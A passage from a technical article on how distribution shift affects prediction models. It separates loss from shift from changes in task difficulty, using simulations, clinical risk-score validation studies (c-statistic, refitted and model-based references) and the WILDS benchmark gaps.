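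In a group of 1,000 older patients, 900 of whom are ill, the X-only model makes about 80 errors, while the oracle for this population makes about one. Of the model's errors, 60 are false alarms on the 100 healthy patients. Nearly all of these false alarms come from readings between 0.37 and 3.24. In the source distribution, such readings came mostly from younger patients who were ill, and the model still classifies them as ill.

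Blaas and colleagues report that the gap also appears in AUC. There was no AUC gap in the prevalence example because the trained classifier and the oracle ranked patients identically. Here a change in the mix of patients changes the best ranking, because a reading of 1.5 can go from one of the most alarming to one of the most reassuring.

The paper states that the X-only model does worse than a random predictor once the share of older patients exceeds 0.8, which does not fit these figures. With the printed parameters, the model's accuracy at that share is 89.7%, while calling everyone ill would score 88%. A misprint would explain the difference. If 20% of younger patients are ill, rather than 20% being healthy, the X-only model becomes less accurate than always guessing the more common class once the share of older patients reaches about 0.84. Its accuracy would then stay between 77% and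 80% over the whole range, while its gap to the oracle would reach 21 points when all patients are older, so accuracy would show almost none of the loss.

### Which inputs the oracle may use

The table has two oracles, and the X-only model falls short of them for different reasons. Write $f_X$ for the X-only model, $f^*_X$ for the best predictor from $X$ on the target, and $f^*_{XV}$ for the best predictor from $X$ and $V$. Then

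$$A_t(f^*_{XV})-A_t(f_X)=\big[A_t(f^*_X)-A_t(f_X)\big]+\big[A_t(f^*_{XV})-A_t(f^*_X)\big].$$

The first bracket is the oracle gap with the inputs held the same, and it measures the loss from shift. (On the source this model has no shortfall from the oracle with the same inputs, so nothing has to be subtracted.) The second bracket is the loss from not knowing $V$, which even a model trained on unlimited target data would suffer. In Scenario 1, rounded to whole points, the split is:

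| Share of older patients | Loss from shift | Loss from missing $V$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 40% (source) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 100% | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The total gap is about eight points for every mix of patients, which is a coincidence of these parameters, but its make-up changes completely. On the source, retraining the X-only model would gain nothing, and the hospital would have to record age to do better. Where all patients are older, recording age would not help a newly trained model because everyone has the same value, and retraining on the marker alone would recover the full eight points.

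If we compared the X-only model only with the oracle that knows $V$, we would find a constant gap and might conclude that the shift did no harm. We would miss an easy improvement if we used only the X-only oracle, because the model shows no gap to it on the source. Blaas and colleagues warn against reading the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of model as loss from shift.

### When the covariate adds little, and when it misleads

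Scenario 2 has the same causal structure, but the disease affects the marker much more than the covariate affects the disease, and the choice of inputs hardly matters. Blaas and colleagues found that all the predictors, with and without $V$, stayed close to the best possible performance over the whole range of targets, and that adding $V$ helped very little but did no harm.

The printed parameters again disagree with the reported result. If half the source patients are in each group, the printed values give the X-only model a gap of 11 points at one end of the range and 14 at the other. Both gaps shrink to less than one point if 15% of the patients with $V=0$ are ill, instead of 15% being healthy. The same correction reconciles the parameters with the result in Scenario 1, so the model's definition probably contains a misprint.

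Scenario 3 uses the second structure, with prevalence fixed at 22%. A single number $p$ is both the share of ill patients who have $V=1$ and the share of healthy patients who have $V=0$. In the source distribution $p$ is 0.2, so $V=1$ is a sign of health, but when $p$ is 0.8, $V=1$ is a sign of illness. The accuracies again come from a hand calculation with the printed parameters.

| $p$ | X-only model, % | X-only oracle, % | Model with $V$, % | Oracle with $V$, % |
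|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (source) | 83.1 | 83.1 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 0.8 | 89.0 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| 1 | 90.9 | 96.5 | 77.1 | 100 |

On the source, including $V$ raises accuracy by more than ten points, so a developer with only source data would certainly include it. At $p=1$, $V$ reveals the disease perfectly, but the model with $V$ uses it in the wrong direction. It misses three quarters of the ill patients, and its accuracy of 77.1% is slightly worse than the 78% from calling everybody healthy. The X-only model is safer, but it also develops a gap of more than five points to the oracle, and its accuracy again rises as the gap grows.

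Whether to include $V$ therefore depends on the causal structure. Blaas and colleagues add that in the second structure either model can perform better, depending on the parameters and the size of the shift. A comparison on source data can't determine whether to include $V$, because the model with $V$ performs better on that data in both Scenario 1 and Scenario 3.

### Invariant predictors

Another way to handle an unstable covariate is to train a predictor that does not depend on it. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) developed such a method for the second structure in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. The method needs $V$ only during training.

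The method first reweights the training data so that $Y$ and $V$ are no longer associated. Each example receives the weight

$$u(y,v)=\frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}.$$

In their chest X-ray experiment, the researchers undersampled women without pneumonia until 90% of the women had the disease, 90% of the men did not, and 30% of all patients were ill. With these proportions, a woman without pneumonia gets a weight of 7 and a woman with pneumonia a weight of one third. The second step adds to the training loss a penalty that measures how much the distribution of the network's internal representations of the X-rays differs between women and men. A larger penalty pushes the network to discard information that distinguishes the two groups.

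Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor on the reweighted population has the same risk on every target in the family, and that no other predictor with constant risk has lower risk. The proof assumes that some part of $X$ is unaffected by $V$ and carries everything $X$ can reveal about the disease. A picture of a bird in front of a background plausibly has such a part. In the simulations of Blaas and colleagues, $X$ is a single number with no such part, because the disease and the covariate both shift it and nobody can undo one shift without knowing the other.

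The team gave the invariant predictor an advantage in the simulations by trying 2,048 random settings and keeping the one with the best accuracy over the whole range of targets, which a developer would not normally know. In Scenario 3, which has the structure the predictor was designed for, it was slightly more robust than the X-only model. In Scenario 1, it did better than the X-only model on some targets and worse on others, and it generally fell short of the X-only oracle.

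A rule can have the same accuracy for every mix of patients and still fall well short of the oracle. In Scenario 1, the mean readings of the two ill groups are 4 apart, and so are those of the two healthy groups. A rule that repeats every 4 units therefore treats young and old alike. Suppose the rule classifies readings from 0 to 2 as ill and readings from 2 to 4 as healthy, and repeats this pattern in both directions. It is right for 68.5% of the ill and 68.5% of the healthy in each age group, so its accuracy is 68.5% for every mix of patients. That is 17 points below the X-only oracle on the source and 31 points below it when all patients are in the older group.

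A model's accuracy can also change when its output ignores $V$. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) shows that if a prediction is independent of $V$ given the disease status $Y$, its risk depends only on its average loss among the ill, its average loss among the healthy, and the prevalence of the disease. When $V$ causes $Y$, a change in $P(V)$ usually changes the prevalence too. In Scenario 1, for example, the rule that calls everybody ill ignores age, but its accuracy rises from 80% to 90% as the population ages.

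Changing prevalence causes a more serious problem for methods that force the representation to have the same distribution on source and target. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that their combined error on the two distributions cannot be small if the prevalences differ enough. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates this limit for a classifier that makes no errors on the source. The target error of such a classifier exceeds half the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the source and target label distributions.

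If the representation has the same distribution on the source and the target, the classifier labels the same share of patients as ill on both. Suppose half the source patients are ill and the classifier makes no errors on the source. It then labels half the target patients as ill too. If only a tenth of them are ill, at least 40% of its labels on the target are wrong.

Makar and colleagues tested each of their chest X-ray models on data with the training association between sex and pneumonia, and again on data where sex carried no information about pneumonia. Risk extrapolation, an earlier method that penalizes variation in risk but does not reweight the data, was steady but weak, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.57. The method Makar and colleagues proposed had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.75. Its AUC fell more than three times as much but was still far higher on the shifted test.

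Part of that loss may be intrinsic difficulty. On the first test, three quarters of the patients with pneumonia were women, compared with about 4% of those without it. Predicting pneumonia from sex alone would give an AUC of 0.86 on that test and 0.5 on the second. The first test is therefore easier for any model that can recognize sex from an X-ray. The experiment had no oracle for either test, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 0.85 to 0.75 is due to difficulty and how much is loss from shift.

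### Keeping an unstable covariate while it helps

A covariate whose relation to the disease may change may be useful if the change is small, but it is dangerous if the change is large. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) give the example of a model that uses a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. The order itself predicts disease, and hospitals differ in whom they test. A model that uses only age has the same risk under every testing policy, even one that tests all the healthy patients and none of the sick. No hospital would adopt that policy, but the model gives up the test results to protect against it. Thams and colleagues call such predictors "overly conservative" when the possible shifts are limited.

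More recent work measures that loss against the best predictor on the target. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) starts from the problem that developers rarely know which features are stable. They have several candidate feature sets, and a model built on one of them can do much worse on the target than the best predictor that uses all the features.

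Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, trace the problem to unrecorded causes. In their example the outcome is a number, $Y=C_1+C_2+\varepsilon_Y$, and only $C_2$ is observed. Another covariate, $X=C_1-C_2+\varepsilon_X$, does not affect $Y$ but is informative about the missing cause $C_1$. In the source, $C_1$, $C_2$, $\varepsilon_Y$ and $\varepsilon_X$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best source model with both covariates predicts $1.5\,C_2+0.5\,X$, while the model restricted to the observed cause predicts $C_2$. Their mean squared errors on several targets follow from these equations (lower is better).

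| Change on the target | $C_2$ only | $C_2$ and $X$ | Oracle with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise in $X$, variance 16 | 2 | 5.5 | 1.94 |
| Extra variation in $C_1$, variance 16 | 18 | 5.5 | 1.94 |

Noise in $X$ does not affect the model that uses only the observed cause, $C_2$. But that model is more sensitive to changes in the hidden cause than the model that also uses $X$, because $X$ would have revealed part of the change. In this example, dropping $X$ helps only if its extra noise has a variance above 2. Even at a variance of 16, the oracle gives $X$ a small weight, but this improves on the model with $C_2$ alone by only 0.06.

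Zuo and Wang propose choosing the covariates anew for each target. Their algorithm trains one predictor per set of covariates on data from many environments. It then learns which set works best based on features of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations. To choose a set for a new target, it needs only unlabelled inputs.

They tested it on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicted from four weather variables, with each day as an environment. The method's mean squared error was 33.8, against 35.1 for ordinary least squares. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only covariates with a stable relation to the outcome, found no acceptable set of covariates, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. A linear model whose coefficients could vary with the day's weather summary had the lowest error, 30.4. The oracle for this class of models can't have a higher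 average error than that, so the gap between invariant causal prediction and the oracle is at least 17.

When the task was to predict income from census data in states absent from training, the adaptive method barely improved on least squares, with an error of 0.614 compared with 0.617. The flexible linear model performed about as well when it learned its own summary of each state. With a fixed summary, its error on Alaska, whose inputs lay far outside the training range, was 24.1, compared with 0.78 for least squares. A flexible model can therefore approximate the oracle on one target and be a very poor reference on another.

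No algorithm can always determine from unlabelled inputs alone whether a model should keep $X$. In the last two rows of the table above, $C_2$ and $X$ have the same joint distribution, but the model should drop $X$ in the first of these rows and keep it in the second. Outcomes from a few dozen target cases would usually be enough to tell the two apart, because the error of the model with $C_2$ alone is 2 in the first row and 18 in the second.

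## Brain-injury risk scores tested on other patient groups

Risk scores use facts known at admission to estimate a patient's chance of surviving a severe head injury. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* (2022) reports 245 tests of 18 such scores on new patients, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.94. In two thirds of the tests, the new patients differed substantially from those used to develop the score. A low AUC in such a test may come from a poor risk score, or from patients so alike that no score could rank them well.

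Medical statisticians call a test on new patients external validation, and they usually call the AUC the c-statistic. Case mix is the composition of a patient population. Statisticians developed two reference values to distinguish a change in case mix from a fault in the score, and one of these values is a version of the oracle.

### Why similar patients lower the c-statistic

Suppose half the patients at a hospital have a 10% risk of dying and half have a 90% risk, and a score gives every patient the right risk. Then 90% of the patients who die come from the high-risk half, and 90% of the survivors come from the low-risk half. If we pick one patient who died and one survivor at random, the patient who died has the higher score 81% of the time, and the two tie 18% of the time. Counting a tie as half gives a c-statistic of 0.90. At a second hospital, half the patients have a 40% risk and half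 have a 60% risk. The same calculation gives 0.60, although the score still gives every patient the right risk and no predictor with the same inputs could rank these patients better.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive a formula for this effect. Suppose a predictor follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ among both the sick and the healthy, and each extra unit adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of disease. The two means are then $\beta\sigma^2$ apart, and the calculation used for the blood marker in the prevalence example gives

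$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma\beta}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

That marker has $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=2$, so its AUC is 0.921. For a score with several predictors, the formula applies to the linear predictor, the weighted sum of a patient's characteristics that the model converts into a risk. Austin and Steyerberg checked this on 9,298 heart-attack patients in Ontario. For a model of 30-day mortality with more than thirty predictors, the formula predicted a c-statistic of 0.855, and the observed value was 0.853. It was less accurate for age alone (0.790 predicted, 0.759 observed), probably because age was further from a normal distribution.

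The c-statistic depends on the spread of the patients and the strength of the predictor only through their product, so a drop in the c-statistic doesn't show which of the two has changed. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) gives an example with one predictor and a c-statistic of 0.740. If the new patients vary half as much, the c-statistic falls to 0.641, though every predicted risk is still correct. It also falls to 0.641 if the patients vary as before but the predictor has half its former effect, and in that case the predicted risks are too extreme.

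### The refitted and the model-based c-statistic

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (*External validity of risk models*, 2010) proposed reference values to separate the effect of case mix from the effect of wrong coefficients. They demonstrated these values on two trials of the drug tirilazad in brain-injured patients.

To get the refitted c-statistic, researchers keep the model's predictors and form, estimate new coefficients on the target patients, and calculate the refitted model's c-statistic. The refitted model is a trained reference, so its c-statistic minus that of the original score estimates the oracle gap in AUC. The comparison covers only a narrow class of models, those with the same predictors and form. The refitted model also has a small unfair advantage because researchers fit and test it on the same patients. This problem is much larger in the electrocardiogram example later.

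The model-based c-statistic is the value we would expect if the original score's risks were right for the target patients. Researchers take each patient's predicted risk, draw an imaginary outcome with that probability, and calculate the c-statistic against the imaginary outcomes. They repeat this at least 100 times and average. In a large sample the average settles at

$$c_{\text{model}}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}p_i(1-p_j)\,\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]}{\sum_{i\neq j}p_i(1-p_j)},$$

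where $p_i$ is the predicted risk of patient $i$ and a tie counts as half. The target patients' real outcomes do not appear in the formula. The value therefore responds to their case mix but not to whether the score is valid for them.

Write $c_s$ and $c_t$ for the score's observed c-statistic on source and target. Adding and subtracting the two reference values gives

$$c_s-c_t=[c_s-c_{\text{model}}]+[c_{\text{model}}-c_{\text{refit}}]+[c_{\text{refit}}-c_t].$$

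The first bracket is the effect of case mix. The second is positive if the predictors are less informative about the outcome in the target than the score's risks imply, and negative if they are more informative. The third is the oracle gap. If the score was close to optimal on the source, the first two brackets add up to the change in intrinsic difficulty, and refitting can recover only the third.

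Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, recommend measuring how much the two patient groups differ before interpreting the score's performance. They compare the spread of the linear predictor in each group and fit a membership model, a classifier that predicts which group a patient came from. If it can't do so reliably, a good test result shows only that the score works again on similar patients. In their example, a score for blood clots in the leg veins, the membership model had a c-statistic of 0.56 for one of the three new groups, so a good result in that group would be little evidence of how well the score transfers to different patients.

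### Fourteen tests of one brain-injury score

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, applied both reference values to 15 studies of traumatic brain injury. They developed a logistic regression model on the international tirilazad trial to predict death within six months from the patient's age, movement responses and pupil reactions. Its c-statistic was 0.71 on that trial (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.74) and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 on the other 14 studies, five of which are shown here.

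| Study | Spread of linear predictor (source = 1) | Observed c | Model-based c | Refitted c | Oracle gap | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.00 |
| SAP | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| NABIS | 1.30 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| HIT I | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| APOE | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.00 |

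In SLIN, the c-statistic fell from 0.71 to 0.68. Refitting the coefficients also gave 0.68, so it did not improve the ranking. The model-based c-statistic was 0.69, which means that most of the fall came from the patients being more alike than those in the source trial.

HIT I has the largest gap of the 14, at 0.07. The score's c-statistic there was 0.72, and refitting raised it to 0.79. These patients varied much more, so they should have been easier to rank, and the c-statistic would have been about 0.77 if the score's risks had been right. A hospital that monitored the c-statistic would have been satisfied, because it had risen slightly.

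SAP and NABIS had almost the same observed c-statistic as SLIN, but the model could have done better on both. The gap averages about 0.02 across all 14 studies. Nieboer and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the refitted values, and gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance or to testing the refitted model on its own data. The gap of 0.07 in HIT I is harder to explain this way.

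The last column of the table comes from a test that uses only the raw c-statistics. *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation* (Wang and Lee, 2015) proposed repeatedly shuffling patients between source and target, each time fitting a model on the shuffled source and measuring its AUC on the shuffled target. The p-value is the share of these AUCs that are below the original model's AUC on the real target. If it is below 0.05, Wang and Lee conclude that the model may need revision before use on the new patients. Otherwise, they write, "we may transport the prediction model".

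This test flagged SLIN, where refitting did not help, but did not flag HIT I, where refitting helped most. The p-value can be small only if the observed AUC is unusually low, so the test misses any loss offset by an easier case mix. Wang and Lee's simulations would not have exposed this problem, because AUC fell in every shift they tried. With 100 cases and 100 controls in each dataset, the test detected between 83% and 93% of those shifts.

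Nieboer and colleagues judged that only two of the ten studies that passed the test should have passed, and that wrong coefficients had a substantial influence in the other eight. One of the eight, APOE, has no oracle gap, because the score ranked its patients as well as a refitted model did. But the score ranked them far better than its own predicted risks implied (0.85 against 0.73), so those risks were probably too high for patients in little danger and too low for those in great danger. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether doctors need the risks themselves or only the ranking of patients.

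The same method suggests that case mix matters a lot in heart disease. In *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) ran 158 tests of 104 published models on patients from clinical trials. The median c-statistic fell from 0.76 at development to 0.64, and the median model-based value was 0.68. Some fall was expected, because trials admit a restricted range of patients, and they attribute about half of it to this narrower case mix. The three medians imply a share nearer two thirds, but they do not cover the same tests, because many of the models had no published c-statistic from development. For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, the c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the model-based value was 0.71, so case mix explained nearly all of the fall.

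Gulati and colleagues call the remaining difference between the model-based and observed values "model invalidity". It differs from an oracle gap because it also includes any loss of information in the predictors themselves, which refitting cannot restore.

### Wrong risks in the right order

Nieboer and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows what a gap in AUC leaves out. A single predictor $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and the log-odds of the outcome are $\beta x$. In the source, the standard deviation is 1 and $\beta$ is 3. They fitted a logistic regression there and tested it on three kinds of target, with samples of 40, 100 or 200 patients and 1,000 repetitions each. The medians for 200 patients were:

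| Target | Standard deviation | $\beta$ | Observed c | Refitted c | Model-based c | Flagged by permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 6% |
| More varied patients, weaker effect | 1.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 2% |
| Less varied patients, same effect | 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 39% |

The permutation test most often flagged the less varied patients, whose risks the model still predicted correctly, and least often flagged the target population with a weaker effect, where the model's predictions were wrong.

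The observed and refitted c-statistics are equal in every row because the model has one predictor. Refitting changes the coefficient of $x$, but the patients stay in the same order unless its sign changes, so the AUC gap is zero no matter how much the effect has weakened.

On the target with the weaker effect, the correct log-odds are $2x$, but the model uses $3x$. It predicts a risk of 98.9% for a patient with $x=1.5$, whose true risk is 95.3%. For a patient with $x=-1.5$, it predicts 1.1%, but the true risk is 4.7%, more than four times as high. A doctor who withheld treatment from patients with a predicted risk below 2% would fail to treat many who should have been treated.

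Log loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, shows the error. On this target it is 0.383 for the model and 0.361 for the oracle, a gap of 0.022. The oracle's log loss is also 0.361 on the source, because the standard deviation times $\beta$ is 3 on both source and target and the true risks have the same distribution. The task is therefore equally hard on both, and the whole increase in the model's log loss is loss from shift. Accuracy with a cutoff at 50% would not show the error either, since the model and the oracle both put that cutoff at $x=0$.

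The model-based value of 0.96 shows that something is wrong, but no predictor using $x$ could reach it on these patients, because the oracle's own c-statistic is 0.92. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (2019) describes a version that corrects the risks before calculating the expected c-statistic. It regresses the real outcomes on the linear predictor and adjusts every patient's log-odds with the resulting intercept and slope. In this simulation the slope would be about two thirds, which turns $3x$ back into $2x$ and lowers the expected value to 0.92.

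Even the model-based value misses one common error. If every patient's predicted odds are too high by the same factor, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found, the model-based and observed results stay very close. They therefore also check the average risk. They prove that if the average is right and the full model-based and observed ROC curves coincide, the model is calibrated, meaning that of the patients given a 30% risk, for example, 30% have the outcome. (The ROC curve, whose area is the AUC, plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold.)

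Errors of this kind are common in practice. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) tested a score for lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 new patients. The AUC was 0.718, compared with 0.708 at development, but the predicted odds were almost three times too high, so a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 26%. The vein-clot score that Debray and colleagues tested underestimated risk when they moved it from general practice to hospital patients, who varied more. Its c-statistic rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but its predicted risks were further off than in either of the other two new groups.

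*Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 112 tests of three heart-disease risk scores that American guidelines and researchers use widely. The scores ranked people by risk about equally well, but all three overestimated risk on average. For every 100 heart attacks and similar events they predicted, 58 to 79 occurred, depending on the score and whether it was for men or women.

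Gulati and colleagues measured how much such errors matter for treatment. They called a model harmful if using it to choose patients for treatment would be worse than treating everybody or nobody, whichever was better. They found that 91% of the models were harmful at one or more treatment thresholds between half and twice the average risk. Resetting each model's average risk to match the new patients lowered this to 73%, and also rescaling its log-odds lowered it to 53%. Neither correction changes the order of the patients (unless the rescaling reverses it), so neither changes the c-statistic. Refitting all the coefficients lowered the share only a little further, to 48%. The corrections look somewhat better than they are, because Gulati and colleagues fitted and tested them on the same patients. But the results suggest that much of the avoidable harm came from wrong risk estimates and would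 not show up in an AUC gap.

### What guidance recommends

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers of advice on testing and updating these models. The papers advise researchers to consider case mix when interpreting a c-statistic, and to report at least two measures of calibration alongside it. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the observed outcome rate. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme (below 1) or too moderate (above 1). A plot of predicted against observed risk should accompany these measures, because a model can be right on average but wrong for the patients at highest risk. The papers treat re-estimating the coefficients as a way to update a model, but it also provides the refitted c-statistic with little extra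 work.

More recent advice puts more weight on the choice of patients and the decisions the score will inform. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, set out the steps of an external validation, from finding a high-quality dataset to assessing the model's clinical usefulness. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) criticizes journals that refuse to publish a new model without an external validation. It argues that this policy encourages tests on small or unrepresentative samples that happen to be available. If the development data are large and represent the intended patients, and the researchers have checked properly for overfitting, an immediate external test may not be needed.

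*An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (2026) estimates that researchers externally validated only about 14% of clinical prediction models in 2025. A closer look at 90 publications found that about a third of the quantities they set out to estimate were only vaguely defined. The paper recommends that researchers state exactly which transfer they are testing, such as to later patients at the same hospitals or to hospitals in another region.

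## The WILDS benchmark and the choice of comparison

A few hundred target patients are enough to refit a risk score with three predictors, but a neural network for photographs or tissue slides needs far more labelled examples. Researchers usually have most of their labels from the source distribution. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) faced this problem when they assembled the ten datasets in *WILDS*, which have shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, countries, cameras and years. They wanted shifts that make standard models perform much worse, so they had to decide which score to compare the target score with.

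Machine-learning researchers call this the "in-distribution" score and usually measure it on held-out source data. Koh and colleagues argue that it should come from the target distribution instead. Their example is a detector that finds wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the plants, in overhead photographs. It is trained on European fields and tested on fields in North America and Australia. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the target fields were denser, a detector would do worse there than in Europe even if it had trained only on target fields. Subtracting its target score from its European score would count that extra difficulty as loss from shift. Comparing two models on the same target images, one trained on the source and one trained with target data, avoids this error.

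### Five ways to get the reference score

Koh and colleagues describe five comparisons.

| Comparison | Reference score comes from | Estimates the oracle gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | A model trained and tested on the target | Yes |
| Mixed-to-test | A model trained on source and target, tested on the target | Yes, usually too low |
| Train-to-train | The original model, tested on the source | Only if source and target are equally hard |
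| Random split | A model trained and tested on shuffled source and target data | Only if the shuffled test data are as hard as the target |
| Average | The original model's average over all groups | No |

The test-to-test comparison is the most direct because it holds the test data fixed and changes only the training data. It is fair only if the target-trained model has as many labelled examples as the source-trained model had. With fewer, the target-trained model falls further short of the oracle, and the measured gap is too small. None of the ten datasets had enough target data, so Koh and colleagues did not use this comparison.

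The mixed-to-test comparison needs less target data. Researchers replace some of the source training data with target examples, keep the training set about the same size, and test on the remaining target data. The result tends to be too low because the model must fit both distributions at once and sees fewer target examples. It can also be too high if the target examples used for training are too similar to the test examples. In RxRx1, one of the ten datasets, the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a small well received, and the dataset has two photographs of each well. The mixed-trained model learns from one photograph of a well in the target batches and is tested on the other, so it may do better partly by recognizing the well, which would not help with new wells.

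Train-to-train measures the drop in performance from source to target, so it requires no target data for training and no second model. It overstates the loss from the shift if the target is harder and understates it if the target is easier. Koh and colleagues rely on it for iWildCam (animal species in photographs from automatic cameras) and Py150 (code completion) because they assigned the cameras and code repositories to source and target largely at random. Random assignment makes the two equally hard only on average. The iWildCam model's accuracy was 62.7% on the 32 randomly chosen validation cameras and 71.6% on the 48 test cameras, but its macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones, was 37.4 on the validation cameras and only 31.0 on the test cameras. If two random sets of new cameras can differ this much, the reported gap of 16.0 could be off by several points.

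A random split changes both the training data and the test data. Koh and colleagues use it for OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset on the biological activity of molecules, to match an earlier benchmark. They expect it to understate the gap there, since many molecules in the shuffled test set still have structures absent from the training set.

The average comparison subtracts a model's score on its worst group from its overall score. It needs no extra data, but it compares the same model on different examples, so it doesn't show what another model could achieve.

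### The ten reported gaps

The results below are for ordinary training, without any method designed for shift. They date from 2020 and 2021, and later models score higher.

| Dataset | What changes | Measure | Comparison | Reference | Target score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | Country | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| FMoW (land use from satellites) | Year, region | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
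| RxRx1 | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| PovertyMap (wealth from satellites) | Country | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| iWildCam | Camera | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue) | Hospital | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Py150 | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
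| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular structure | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Amazon (star ratings) | Reviewer | Accuracy, 10th-percentile reviewer | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

Only the first four rows estimate an oracle gap. The two largest numbers in the last column, for CivilComments and Camelyon17, come from comparisons that do not control for difficulty.

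In CivilComments, each group consists of either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim". An oracle for such a group would be meaningless, because if every comment is toxic, a rule that calls everything toxic is always right. Part of the 36.2-point gap reflects the trade-off between the two kinds of error, as with the blood marker's cutoff. When Koh and colleagues gave toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training, the worst group's accuracy rose to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell only to 89.8%. A more sensible reference would be a model trained on all the comments that mention one identity, toxic or not. But comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train a good model. Some groups may also be harder for any model, because human raters disagree more about them.

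Chance explains part of the Amazon gap, since each target reviewer contributes only 75 reviews. Koh and colleagues calculate that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, its measured accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still be 65.4%, 6.5 points below the average. The other 11.6 points could come from shift or from difficulty, since some people's star ratings are hard to infer from their reviews.

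The choice of training settings also affects the gaps. Koh and colleagues chose settings on validation data that differed from the source, which they say makes the gaps slightly too small. But the effect was large for Camelyon17, where choosing settings on held-out source data gave an accuracy of 98.7% on the source and 65.8% on the target, a gap of 32.9 points instead of 22.9.

### How much of each drop was difficulty

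The appendices of *WILDS* give both a train-to-train and a mixed-to-test result for several datasets, and these two results are enough to split the drop. The calculation below uses the same version of the identity as Calderon and colleagues, with the model's own source score as the source reference.

| Dataset and measure | Trained model on source | Mixed-trained reference on target | Trained model on target | Drop | Change in difficulty | Oracle gap |
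|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat, accuracy | 77.1 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 27.5 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 82.9 | 71.0 | 22.2 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 59.7 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 58.3 | 48.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 35.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 6.0 | −3.9 | 9.9 |

(The target scores for GlobalWheat and Camelyon17 cover only the images left after some had moved into the training set.)

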